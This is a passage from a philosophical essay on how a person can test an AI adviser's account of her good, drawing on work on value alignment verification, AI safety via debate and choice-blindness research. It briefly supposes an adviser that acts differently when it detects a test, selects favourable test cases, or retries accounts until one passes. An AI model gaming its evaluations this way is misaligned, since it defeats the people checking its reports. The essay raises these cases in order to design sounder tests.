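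Unlike Candace, the adviser cannot plead ignorance, because it wrote the account and can probably predict how Mara would react to the consideration about her friend. Bromwich and Millum also count silence as deception when it suggests something false, as when a doctor lists a drug's side effects and leaves out a serious one. By presenting a page as the explanation of why Mara should move, the adviser suggests that the page includes the weightiest reason. So on both their view and Dougherty's, an adviser that knowingly leaves out the consideration about her friend cannot rely on Mara's consent to the move.

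The two views give different results if the adviser makes an honest mistake. Suppose it reasonably believes that Mara would not mind about the friend, but she would. Bromwich and Millum could say that she validly consented to the move, because nobody controlled her decision. But she has not endorsed the full account, because she would have rejected its main reason. What she has endorsed depends on her own attitudes, even though the adviser's duties depend on what it knows. Dougherty's test may therefore be the better model for endorsement even if it is too strict for consent.

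### Who can apply the test

Mara cannot apply the omission test herself, because she would have to read an omitted detail to find out whether it would change her mind. She can ask the adviser whether it has left out anything that would matter to her. If it says no, she cannot check that answer without the other 235 considerations. A second adviser could confirm it, but she would then need a reason to believe the second adviser.

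More pages would not solve this. O'Neill argues that patients often already face more information and fine print than anyone has time for, so adding to it cannot be the answer. Mara could read a random sample of the missing considerations, which would work well if many of them were deal-breakers. If 24 of the 235 were, a sample of twenty would include at least one about 89% of the time. But if the friend were the only deal-breaker, the sample would miss her about 91% of the time.

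The adviser's answer may also depend on wording, as Mara's reaction to the eighteen remaining visits to her mother did. The adviser could describe the same consideration as "less time with someone you love" or as "fewer nights lying awake". If the first description would change Mara's mind and the second would not, there is no fact about whether the consideration is a deal-breaker until someone chooses a description.

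Still, Mara needs less trust in the adviser to accept this assurance than to accept the whole account. "Nothing I left out would change your mind" is a forecast of her reactions, which she can test. The adviser could write down how it expects her to respond to fifty of the missing considerations, including some it expects to upset her. She could then read the considerations and compare her reactions with the predictions, without needing to know what was really good for her. If the predictions were accurate, she would have good evidence for the adviser's assurance about the remaining considerations of the same kind.

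The omission test gives no answer for considerations in the full account that Mara cannot understand. If one depends on the difference between two sorts of tiredness that no human has ever told apart, she has no reaction to it for the adviser to predict. The adviser could predict her reaction to a simplified version, but that version would be another summary.

### Approving whatever else the account says

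The adviser might deal with these by adding "Everything else in the account is also correct" to the page. Accepting that sentence would commit Mara to all 245 considerations. But the sentence doesn't describe any of them, so she can evaluate only the adviser or the way it produced the account.

People often delegate like this. A diner who orders whatever the chef recommends has agreed to pay for snails if the chef serves them. But she has not judged that snails taste good, and the chef could not truthfully tell another customer that she had. Mara may have excellent reasons for delegating, but they would not make her approval of the adviser a judgment about her friend.

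Christian theologians have a much older name, *implicit faith*, for assent to things that a person cannot state. In his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent, *Question 2. The act of faith*), Thomas Aquinas holds that people must explicitly believe the primary articles of faith. For lesser points, such as that Abraham had two sons or that David was the son of Jesse, they need only be ready to believe whatever Scripture contains. Once someone clearly understands that Scripture contains a particular point, he must believe it explicitly.

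On this definition, implicit belief is a readiness that a person can turn out to lack. Mara might sincerely approve of the rest of the account and then refuse to accept the consideration about her friend. Her approval, like the puppy buyer's intention, would have had a limit she had never thought to mention.

Aquinas also answers the objection that this arrangement is unsafe because ordinary believers depend on learned people who may be wrong. He replies that ordinary believers' faith is implicit in that of the learned only so far as the learned keep to divine teaching. If a teacher strays, a believer who thought the teacher was sound is not harmed, unless the believer obstinately holds to an error of his own.

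The reply shows that Mara can delegate her approval in two ways. She can approve of whatever is truly good for her, in which case she approves of the adviser's account only if it is correct. Or she can approve of whatever the adviser says, which commits her to the account, including its mistakes. Aquinas could treat the two as nearly the same because he believed that God cannot lie and that the universal Church cannot err, but Mara has no such guarantee about her adviser.

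John Calvin, the sixteenth-century Protestant reformer, rejected implicit faith. In *Of Faith. The Definition of It. Its Peculiar Properties*, a chapter of his *Institutes* (Christian Classics Ethereal Library), he argues that faith consists in knowledge, not in ignorance combined with submission to the Church. He complains that people who believe implicitly accept even monstrous errors if the Church prescribes them, and excuse themselves by saying that they believe nothing definitely, but only on the condition "if such is the faith of the Church".

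The complaint applies to Mara's blanket approval. If the adviser had swapped the weights on friendship and sleep, she would have approved the account in the same words, so no one can tell from her approval which weights she accepts. A defender of Aquinas could answer that he requires believers to believe the main articles of faith explicitly. Mara's position is similar if the ten considerations on her page are the main ones, but not if the page leaves out the ones with the most weight.

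Calvin concedes that some faith is implicit. Christ's disciples trusted him as their teacher long before they understood what he taught, and the women who brought spices to his tomb had a true faith although they did not expect him to rise. Calvin calls this a preparation for faith, and distinguishes it from contented ignorance by the believer's willingness to learn more. If Mara approves of the rest of the account before reading it, then reads on and withdraws her approval from anything she cannot accept, she has begun to endorse the account, but she has not endorsed the line about her friend until she reaches it.

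## Checking the account against cases the person can judge

Mara has endorsed only the lines of the account she has read, but she can test the others indirectly by checking the conclusions they help produce. For example, the full account implies which of two flats she should rent, a question she can answer competently herself. If the account does well on such cases, she may have some reason to rely on it in cases she cannot judge.

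Suppose a friend draws up fifty of these choices, about flats, clients, holidays and evening classes. The adviser must work out a verdict on each from the full account, using the same weights that led it to recommend teaching, and seal the list. Mara writes down her own answers, and they compare. If the adviser predicted Mara's answers instead, it could match her every time without knowing anything about her good.

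Mara answers before reading the verdict because it may influence her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry reports a similar worry that philosophers' judgments about cases may be influenced by the principles they already hold. Some writers therefore propose testing principles against the general public's judgments.

### Correcting either side

The philosopher John Rawls named the method of *reflective equilibrium*, which Norman Daniels later developed. A person starts with her judgments about cases, looks for principles that explain them, and revises either until the two agree. Rawls wanted her to use judgments she had made when she was reasonably well informed, was not frightened or upset, and had nothing to gain from the answer. These are good rules for choosing Mara's cases. She can judge well between two flats on a quiet afternoon, but she probably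 can't judge well whether to lend money to a friend who is crying in her kitchen.

Rawls would also discard judgments made with hesitation. Raz objected that low confidence makes a judgment likely to be rejected during reflection but gives no reason to exclude it beforehand. Mara could keep her hesitant answers and note how sure she was of each.

Rawls treats even firm convictions as only "provisional fixed points", so when the account and the person's judgment disagree, either may need correcting. If Mara picks the larger flat and the smaller one ranks higher in the account, the adviser may point out that the larger one is above a bakery where work starts at four in the morning, and she may change her answer. If, according to the account, she should skip a trip with her sister because the journey is tiring, but she has never regretted such a trip, the adviser may have to give tiredness less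 weight.

Daniels saw a danger of circularity, so he required the wider theories that support a principle to rest partly on judgments other than the ones the principle already fits. Suppose the adviser infers from Mara's choices of flats that she values quiet, then cites her love of quiet as further proof that the account is right about flats. The adviser has then counted the same choices twice. A record of how she slept in each flat would be separate evidence.

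### What a disagreement shows

An account that is more accurate than Mara's own judgment should sometimes disagree with her. Suppose each case has two options and she is right about 90 cases in 100. A perfect account would agree with her in those 90, while an account that copied her judgments, including her mistakes, would agree in all 100. The perfect account would have about one chance in 200 of matching her on all of fifty random cases, so if the adviser matches her on all fifty, she should suspect it of copying her.

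A disagreement therefore doesn't refute the account, but it can count heavily against it in cases that Mara rarely gets wrong. Suppose she has either a perfect account or a poor one that is right 70 per cent of the time and makes its mistakes independently of hers. In cases she gets right 99 times in 100, the perfect account would disagree with her 1 per cent of the time and the poor one about 30 per cent. If she initially thinks the two equally likely, one disagreement should lower her confidence that she has the perfect account from 50 to about 3 per cent. In cases she gets right only 80 times in 100, the accounts would disagree with her 20 and 38 per cent of the time, and one disagreement should lower her confidence only to about 34 per cent.

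The most useful cases are therefore ones that the person is sure about but that a mistaken account would probably get wrong. Hardly any account would imply that she should stop eating, so finding that an account agrees with her about that gives her little evidence that it is correct.

### What each answer rules out

If the account adds up weights, her answers limit what those weights can be. Let *w* be the list of weights and *d* the list of differences between two options, one for each consideration. The account prefers the first option if

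*w* · *d* > 0.

The weightings that make the two options equal form a flat boundary through the space of possible weightings. If Mara prefers the first option, and her answer is right, every weighting on the side that favors the second is wrong. Her first answer therefore rules out half of the possible weightings. Each later answer rules out some of the rest, though not always half.

Suppose only evenings with friends and good nights' sleep matter. Mara would give up one evening for one good night, but not two evenings for one good night, so a good night must be worth between one and two evenings to her. An account that values it at 1.2 evenings and another that values it at 1.8 both fit her answers. But three evenings are better for her than two good nights on the first account, and worse on the second.

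Asking her about that choice would halve the remaining range, and ten well-chosen questions would narrow it about a thousandfold. But 245 considerations have 244 such ratios, so narrowing each one that much, one at a time, would take 2,440 questions.

Some weights would remain unknown however many questions she answered. If the two options in every case she can judge differ only in the ten considerations she can follow, the other 235 entries in *d* are always zero. Her answers then place no limits on those weights, so two accounts could match her on every case and still give different answers about whether she should teach.

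### A driving test for values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) gave an early formal treatment of this kind of check in *Value Alignment Verification*. They wanted a short test, like a driving test, that a person could give any robot to find out whether it shared her values. They assumed that the robot always does what scores highest on its reward function, and that this function and the person's are both weighted sums of the same features. The robot passes if every behavior that scores highest on its reward function also scores highest on the person's.

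Under these assumptions, the tester only has to check that the robot's weights fall within the region her own preferences allow, without learning the weights themselves. She can also skip questions whose answers follow from the answers to others. In one example, a robot crosses an island where reaching the goal is worth 50 points, each ordinary square subtracts 1 and each water square subtracts 50. The tester needs to ask only whether the robot would rather reach the goal than cross more squares, and whether it would rather cross ordinary squares than water.

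Such certainty requires the robot to act on stable values. A tester who can only watch what a robot does, and knows nothing about how it chooses, cannot prove from any finite number of observations that it is aligned, because a robot that acts at random might make the right choice every time by luck.

Brown and colleagues also tried the method in a driving simulation. When a program with hidden values stood in for the person, the best tests were 100 per cent accurate, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions the program had answered. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was 72 per cent accurate. People answer less consistently than a program, which may explain part of the difference.

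Two of the assumptions do not fit Mara's case. Brown and colleagues treat the person's values as the truth, so a robot that disagrees with her is wrong by definition. They also assume that the robot and the person use the same features. They defend this by noting that robots can now detect when their features fail to explain someone's answers and ask for the missing ones. Mara has the opposite problem, because the adviser's account uses distinctions that she lacks.

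Later work does not require finding the exact weights. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) selects questions so that the weightings that are still possible come to rank the options the same way. Ideally, these options resemble those the system will face in use. A tester could likewise skip a question about Mara's flats if no answer would change which accounts favour teaching.

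### What 59 agreements establish

Mara may care less about the exact weights than about how often the account's verdicts differ from hers. If they differ in at least 5 per cent of cases, the chance that 59 random cases contain no disagreement is at most 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or 4.8 per cent. So if all 59 agree, she can rule out a disagreement rate above 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent, she would need 299 agreements. If she allowed one disagreement, she would need 93 cases to rule out a rate above 5 per cent.

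The account can match Mara's judgements and still be wrong. If she is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the account differs from her in only 5 per cent, it shares at least half of her mistakes and could be wrong in as many as 15 per cent of cases.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, prove a similar bound for a system that must meet many requirements, each of which a tester can check only by sampling. For Mara, one requirement might concern flats and another clients. By their formula, she could check nine examples of each of 120 kinds of decision, or 1,080 questions in all. If the account met its target on every kind, she could rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a true shortfall of more than 20 percentage points on more than 5 per cent of kinds. They add that passing such a test does not give the probability that the system is sound, which also depends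 on how plausible its soundness was beforehand.

The adviser must also finish the account before the test. If it revises the account in response to Mara's answers, as in reflective equilibrium, she needs new cases to test the revised version. It also must not keep trying accounts until one passes. An account whose verdicts differ from hers in 5 per cent of cases has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing the 59-case test, but if the adviser tries twenty such accounts on separate sets of cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent.

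### From easy cases to hard ones

These figures apply only to cases of the kind Mara sampled. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a cow detector that does well on pictures of cows in grassy fields but fails on cows standing on sand, because it relied on the grass. Similarly, an account might do well on choices of flats and evening classes because they mostly involve rent, noise and free time, then fail on a change of career. Mara most needs the account for cases she cannot judge, and a random sample of cases she can judge includes none of them.

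She therefore needs a reason to think success on easy cases carries over to hard ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses the same problem in training AI systems to do work that people cannot reliably assess. Trainers can rely on success at easier tasks to carry over, or they can break the hard task into parts that people can assess. The paper warns that easier tasks show only how a system behaves in the setting where people evaluate it.

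*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that earlier studies of language models disagree. Some found that models trained on easy examples did almost as well on hard tests as models trained on hard ones, while others found an advantage for hard examples. Even a clear result would be about how models learn, and wouldn't show whether an account that is right about Mara's flats is also right about her career.

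Better evidence might come from the account's structure. If it gives an hour with friends the same weight in choosing a flat as in choosing a career, her answers about flats also help test its advice about careers. An engineer could check whether the weight is the same without knowing whether it is correct. But McDowell's point about silencing gives some reason to expect weights to change between small decisions and large ones, in which case a correct account would not use the same weight throughout.

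Mara cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether the adviser uses the same weights for the move as for the flats. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that finite tests may not identify a system's values if the system can pick up signs that it is being evaluated. An adviser that recognised a question about flats as a test could use different weights for the move. Mara should have it commit to one written account for both, and have someone check that the account contains no special rule for careers.

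Mara could also sort the cases by difficulty and see whether her agreement with the account falls as they get harder. Suppose it drops from 96 per cent on easy cases to 80 per cent on hard ones. The account may be less accurate on hard cases, or Mara may be, and she can't tell which from the comparison.

A more informative test would use cases that Mara will be able to judge later, much as anyone can eventually check the prediction in Goldman's eclipse example. Before her term of Saturday mornings, the adviser could seal its verdicts on thirty choices that depend on noticing whether a child is following a sentence. Mara would judge the same choices at the end of the term. If the account did as well on these as on the flats, it would have passed a test on cases that were once too hard for her. Someone other than the adviser should teach her, because the adviser's lessons might simply train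 her to agree with it. The test would still not cover distinctions that she never learns.

### Who chooses the cases

An adviser that chooses its own test cases can make a poor account look excellent. If the account disagrees with Mara in 300 of the 1,000 cases she can judge, the adviser can pick 59 test cases from the other 700. A safer method is to list the decisions in her diary from the past ten years and draw cases from that list at random.

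Random draws can miss rare disasters. If the account gives a terrible verdict in one case in 1,000, a sample of 59 has about a 6 per cent chance of including one. A rival adviser rewarded for finding disagreements might find such a case quickly. Mara could not use the rival's cases to estimate how often the account fails, because the rival would not have chosen them at random. But even one could be enough reason to distrust the account if she was certain about the case and her own adviser had no good answer.

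If the rival finds no serious fault in the account, that is evidence that there is none only to the extent that the rival would probably have found one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI could look for requirements a test has missed, but warn that this AI might have the same blind spots as the system under test.

### Debating one line of the account

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having the rival argue with the adviser in front of a human judge. Two AI systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. One wins only if the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

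"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither debater expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge follows only one line of argument rather than hearing every argument about every destination. That line is still evidence about the rest, because each debater had reason to attack the other's weakest point.

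Suppose the adviser claims that the 245 considerations favour moving by 30 points in total. A rival disputes this, so the adviser splits the considerations in half and says that one half contributes 50 points and the other minus 20. If the total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong too. The rival says which figure is wrong, and the adviser splits that half again. After at most eight splits, a single consideration is left, and Mara judges only that. This reduces a claim she could not assess to one she can, provided the weights simply add up and she understands that consideration.

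Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from computation theory. A judge who can make only short calculations can check an answer that comes with a short proof. If she watches two perfect debaters, she can settle a probably much larger class of questions, including who wins a complex board game of limited length. In a small experiment, they also had a program identify handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time, but only 74.4 per cent if the liar did not have to name its digit at the start. Mara should therefore have both advisers commit to their claims before they argue.

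The judge in that experiment was a program, and Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe what they already want to believe. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that an early study by Parrish and colleagues found no improvement in judges' accuracy, but a later study using questions about the same stories found one. In the later study, judges could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

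### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which arose when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters might know that the conclusion was false, but the honest one could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, so the judge cannot easily tell a sound argument from a flawed one.

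One example uses a very large number that is known not to be prime but that nobody can factor. A dishonest debater who claims that it has no prime factors picks a value *X* and says that there are none below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors.

In Mara's debate, the rival may know that 30 points is too many because people like Mara rarely gain that much from moving, yet not know which half contains the mistake. Mara could check some considerations at random, but a small sample would probably miss a single mistake or deal-breaker. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not overturn it. They think many important decisions have no such argument behind them. An expert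 may know the answer through concepts and experience without being able to turn them into steps a layperson could check.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses vastly more. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to produce, even when an AI could judge a short version. Mara's adviser would have to spell out its full account in steps she could follow, which it already could not do.

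A newer protocol, presented in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), keeps the short debate but changes what each side must do. A *prover* breaks its claim into smaller ones, and an *estimator* gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability it disputes and say whether it is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden a flaw that neither side can find, the estimator can give the smaller claims low probabilities, and the prover cannot reliably show that any of them is unreasonable. Under certain assumptions, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computation than the prover.

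This protocol can reject good arguments. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the conclusion. Suppose the case for moving requires 100 independent claims all to be true. If each has a probability of 99.9 per cent, the case holds with a probability of 90 per cent, but if each has a probability of 99 per cent, that falls to 37 per cent. The estimator could therefore defeat the case even if it was sound. If the adviser had an argument that still held when several claims failed, it would do better to use that one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they have mitigated the problem but not solved it. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which came from how that preprint defined stability.

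Their guarantees also depend on people judging the smallest questions correctly. If the debate comes down to whether a good night's sleep is worth more to Mara than an evening with her friends, and she gets that wrong, even perfect debaters will lead her to the wrong verdict.

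## Whether people can tell a true summary of their good from a false one

Asking Mara whether the one-page summary describes her would be much quicker than testing the account on flats and holidays, which takes fifty sealed verdicts and a patient friend. But her agreement, like her endorsement at the end of the staged lessons, is evidence only to the extent that she would have rejected a false summary. Psychologists have been giving people false reports about themselves since the 1940s, and people have accepted most of them.

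### One sketch for thirty-nine students

For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Bertram Forer gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions. A week later he gave each of them a personality sketch and asked them to rate, from 0 to 5, how well it described them. The average rating was 4.26. Every student had received the same thirteen statements, which Forer had taken mostly from an astrology book. One statement was that the reader tended to be critical of himself.

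The students had reason to agree, since most of those statements are true of most people. Their mistake was to infer that a statement had been written about them because it was true. If Mara's page says that she wants useful work but also needs time to herself, she will agree, and so would nearly every other translator. "You lie awake after your friend phones" is a better line to test, because most people would reject it.

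Psychologists call this the Forer effect, the Barnum effect or the personal validation effect. According to *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), researchers have replicated it extensively, and people often prefer a description they think was written for them to a general one with identical content. The paper also describes an experiment in which participants found fictitious AI predictions about themselves more valid, personal, reliable and useful when the predictions were favourable. Mara may therefore agree too readily with a page that praises her patience with children.

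*Divination by Prompt* (2026) examines posts by Chinese social media users who had asked chatbots to tell their fortunes. Of those who took a clear position on whether it worked, a substantial share called the chatbot DeepSeek highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. The paper attributes this largely to the Forer effect and to people's habit of remembering correct guesses and forgetting wrong ones. One such correct guess was that a user had changed schools as a child. Mara could guard against this by marking every line of her page true or false before she judges the whole.

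### Defending answers they had not given

People easily accept a vague sketch of themselves, but they also accept specific reports that are false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but for three of the fifteen pairs they used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected one. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that people noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*.

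Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used the same trick with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people how far they agreed with a list of moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements and asked participants to explain their answers. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

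Wu has since found the effect in people who compare chatbot answers, a common way of collecting data to train AI systems. Fifty people each picked the better of two answers and then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, the new page showed the rejected answer labelled as their choice. They missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, was instead shown an answer describing Lucifer as a planet and praised it as specific and accurate.

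Some people who did not object to a swap may still have partly noticed it. Some gave reasons that fitted their original choice better than the answer on the page, and nine who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Mara might likewise sense that something on her page is slightly wrong and approve it anyway.

Mara has much firmer views about her own life than anyone has about two strangers' faces, and holding firm views seems to help people notice reversals. According to Wu, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversed moral and political opinions, a far higher share than of the reversed faces. Mara would surely object to a line that said she disliked her mother's company, but she might well miss one that ranked sleep slightly above friendship when the reverse was true. That ranking could still decide whether she should move.

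Asking her why she approves would not help much. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, which Wu describes, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When explaining their preference, none mentioned the pair's position, and they cited differences that did not exist.

### The feeling of understanding

Mara could also approve a page because it seems to make sense. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people (sixteen graduate students in the first study) to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write out step by step how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People overrated themselves much less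 about facts, such as the capitals of countries, or about procedures.

The line "teaching would suit you because you need to see the effect of your work" seems to explain something. Before Mara approves it, she could write down how seeing the effect of her work would make her life better, and why translating does not let her see it. If she gets stuck after one sentence, she has only recognised a familiar phrase. Her feeling of understanding the line was then not a good reason to accept it, though the line may still be true.

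### Cards that people helped to write

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman asked people directly about summaries of their values in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A chatbot interviews each person about how to handle a difficult situation, then writes a *values card*, a short statement of what that person attends to when making such a choice. Participants also judge which of two cards is wiser in a given situation, and the researchers combine these judgments into a "moral graph". Meaning Labs promotes the cards on its page *Our Tech* as a way for people to recognise their own values and connect with other people's.

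Five hundred Americans went through this process on three questions chosen to be divisive. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent felt the process had represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair. Participants overwhelmingly endorsed the cards and reported that they came away with a better idea of what mattered to them.

This is good evidence that people like the process, which is important if the purpose is to find values that a community will accept, but it is weaker evidence that the cards are true. Forer's students gave his sketch about 85 per cent of the highest possible rating, though he had written it without using anything they told him. To interpret the 89.1 per cent, we would need to know how many people would have felt represented by a card that a chatbot had written for somebody else. The conversation might also have persuaded a participant to adopt the value on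 her card, in which case her endorsement would be sincere but would not be evidence that the card described her beforehand.

### A chatbot's portrait of twenty people

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) did include false portraits. Twenty people chatted for about a month with a program called Day, each sending it 159 messages on average. Day behaved like a curious friend and did not ask about values. The participants also completed a standard 57-item questionnaire covering nineteen values, such as tradition, achievement and care for nature. In a long interview afterwards, they examined language models' portraits of them.

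In one part of the interview, they read unlabelled answers to five questions and rated each from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Two questions were about wealth and about community versus individual freedom. Each participant had written the other three, as questions they would use to decide whether someone could be a friend. A language model wrote four answers to each question, and imitated someone different in each. The average ratings were:

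| Whom the answer imitated | Wealth | Community | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, using the chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant, using the questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Someone with random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The participant's opposite | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

People could therefore tell true portraits from false ones to some extent, but the answers based on random values scored well above the opposites. Some participants said these random answers were nice, or general enough to cover any kind of value, which is the Forer effect again. If the ratings were independent and followed bell curves, a chat-based answer to a participant's own question would beat an opposite one about 92 per cent of the time, but a random one only about 72 per cent. An opposite is too easy a test, because nobody is likely to give Mara a summary of her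 exact opposite by mistake.

The ratings also mixed values with style, because the chat-based answers copied how participants wrote. One participant recognised her "exact words". It is fairer to compare the answers based on the questionnaire with those based on random values, since the model had only a set of value scores to work from in both cases. The answers based on true scores were still rated between 0.9 and 1.3 points higher.

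Participants also compared charts of their values without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the chart from their own questionnaire, and five preferred the one a language model had inferred from their chats. If they had been guessing, the chance of 15 or more choosing their own would have been about 2 per cent. They may have remembered their answers, though, and the questionnaire is not always the better guide. One of the five realised she had misread some of its questions, and another said Koreans tend to pick answers in the middle.

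The model's predictions fell within one point of people's own answers 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for two people choosing at random from a six-point scale. Even this comparison can make the model look better than it is. On the importance of forming one's own views, it came within a point 74.6 per cent of the time but scored only 0.01 on a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Presumably nearly everyone in the group thought forming their own views was important, so a model that gave everybody the same high score would have done as well. On humility, it came within a point less often, 58.7 per cent of the time, but scored 0.48 on the corrected measure, so it had learned something about how people differed on that question.

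By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. But this was an opinion about AI in general, given after they had read the model's explanations, which were sometimes too persuasive. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model rated it 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. After reading this, he decided that the model was right and that he just didn't think about it. A later paper, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), reports that some participants revised their view of themselves on the spot, and that several noticed this happening. The blind ratings are better evidence than the final opinions, although the sample was small, averaged 23 years old and came from the researchers' own networks.

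### A yardstick that moves

A person can compare a portrait only with her present sense of what matters to her, and a conversation with a machine may change that sense. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 200 American adults. Each participant wrote advice about three real dilemmas, one of which concerned a better-paid job in another city. After each piece of advice, they answered a different third of the questionnaire that Yun and colleagues used.

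Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending an action or arguing for any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that set out the considerations. Nobody had AI help with the third dilemma.

The researchers subtracted the importance people gave to tradition, security and concern for others from the importance they gave to independence, pleasure and success. After the conversations, this difference rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points (roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations) more than it did in the group that only read. The participants moved from slightly favouring social values to slightly favouring personal ones, mainly because they rated success and power higher. One task later, the gap between the groups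 was close to zero.

So if the adviser discussed the move with Mara and then showed her the page, a line that overstated her ambition might look truer to her than it had that morning. She could not rely on her opinion of the adviser as a warning, because participants' ratings of the chatbots did not predict whose values had shifted. The shift faded quickly, which is reassuring, but the experiment involved one short conversation about a stranger's problem. Conversations about her own life over several months might have a more lasting effect. The conversations in the experiment took about four minutes longer than the reading, which may account for some of the difference.

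Accepting a false report can also change people. Wu cites experiments in which people later preferred faces they had been wrongly told they chose, and others in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. If Mara approves a page that wrongly describes her as caring little about city life, she may begin to care less about it. If she does, asking her again next month would seem to confirm the mistake.

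### What a good test needs

Mara's approval would be stronger evidence that a page was true if she had also seen false pages, if the pages made claims specific enough to be wrong, and if she had recorded her own answers before reading any. In the choice-blindness experiments, people defended answers they had not given, and the experimenters could tell only because they had kept the originals.

| Study | False versions | Specific claims | Answers recorded beforehand |
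|---|---|---|---|
| Forer | One sketch for everyone, with no true version | No | Yes, but he ignored them |
| Johansson and colleagues; Hall and colleagues; Wu | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* | No | Partly | No |
| Yun and colleagues | Yes, opposite and random | Partly | Yes |

The choice-blindness experiments meet all three conditions, but they tested single choices and opinions, not summaries of a life. Yun and colleagues came closest to testing Mara's page, though their test would have been harder if the false version had been the portrait of another participant with a similar background.

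Defenders of short summaries can reply that these failures mostly concern a single impression, and that repeated, specific checks may do better. In principle they should, as an example shows. Suppose Mara accepts 90 per cent of true lines and 60 per cent of false ones, and initially thinks the page is equally likely to be entirely true or entirely false. If she accepts one line, her confidence that the page is true should rise only to 60 per cent. If she judges ten lines independently and accepts them all, it should rise to 98 per cent.

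The evidence that specific questions help is mixed. Participants in Yun and colleagues' study were best at distinguishing themselves from someone with opposite values on the questions they had written themselves, where the gap was 2.6 points, compared with about 1.9 on the others. But those questions didn't make them any better at distinguishing themselves from someone with random values. If Mara's admiration for the adviser inclines her to accept every line, ten answers may also provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

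Line-by-line checking is also much better at detecting a false page than a single false line. If nine lines are true and one may be false, accepting all ten should raise her confidence in the doubtful line from 50 to only 60 per cent, because accepting the other nine gives her no evidence about it. She also needs to see a false version of that line. Someone could prepare two copies of the page, one as the adviser wrote it and one with the weights on sleep and friendship swapped, and show them to her some weeks apart. This test doesn't require anyone to know which weights are correct. If she approves both copies, her approval is no evidence about those weights.

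If she approves only the adviser's copy, that is some evidence that its weights are right, provided she is a good judge of how much sleep and friendship matter to her. She probably is, since she has lived with both for forty years. But she has not spent years teaching, so she might find both "you will come to love it" and "you will tire of it" plausible.

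## What understanding adds to trust

Suppose Mara's page is accurate, and the adviser's record gives her good reason to think so. She takes the adviser's word that she should teach in the town. She is right, but she does not see why teaching there would be good for her. To say what she is missing, we need to know what understanding is, a question philosophers have discussed mostly in connection with morality.

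### What someone who understands can do

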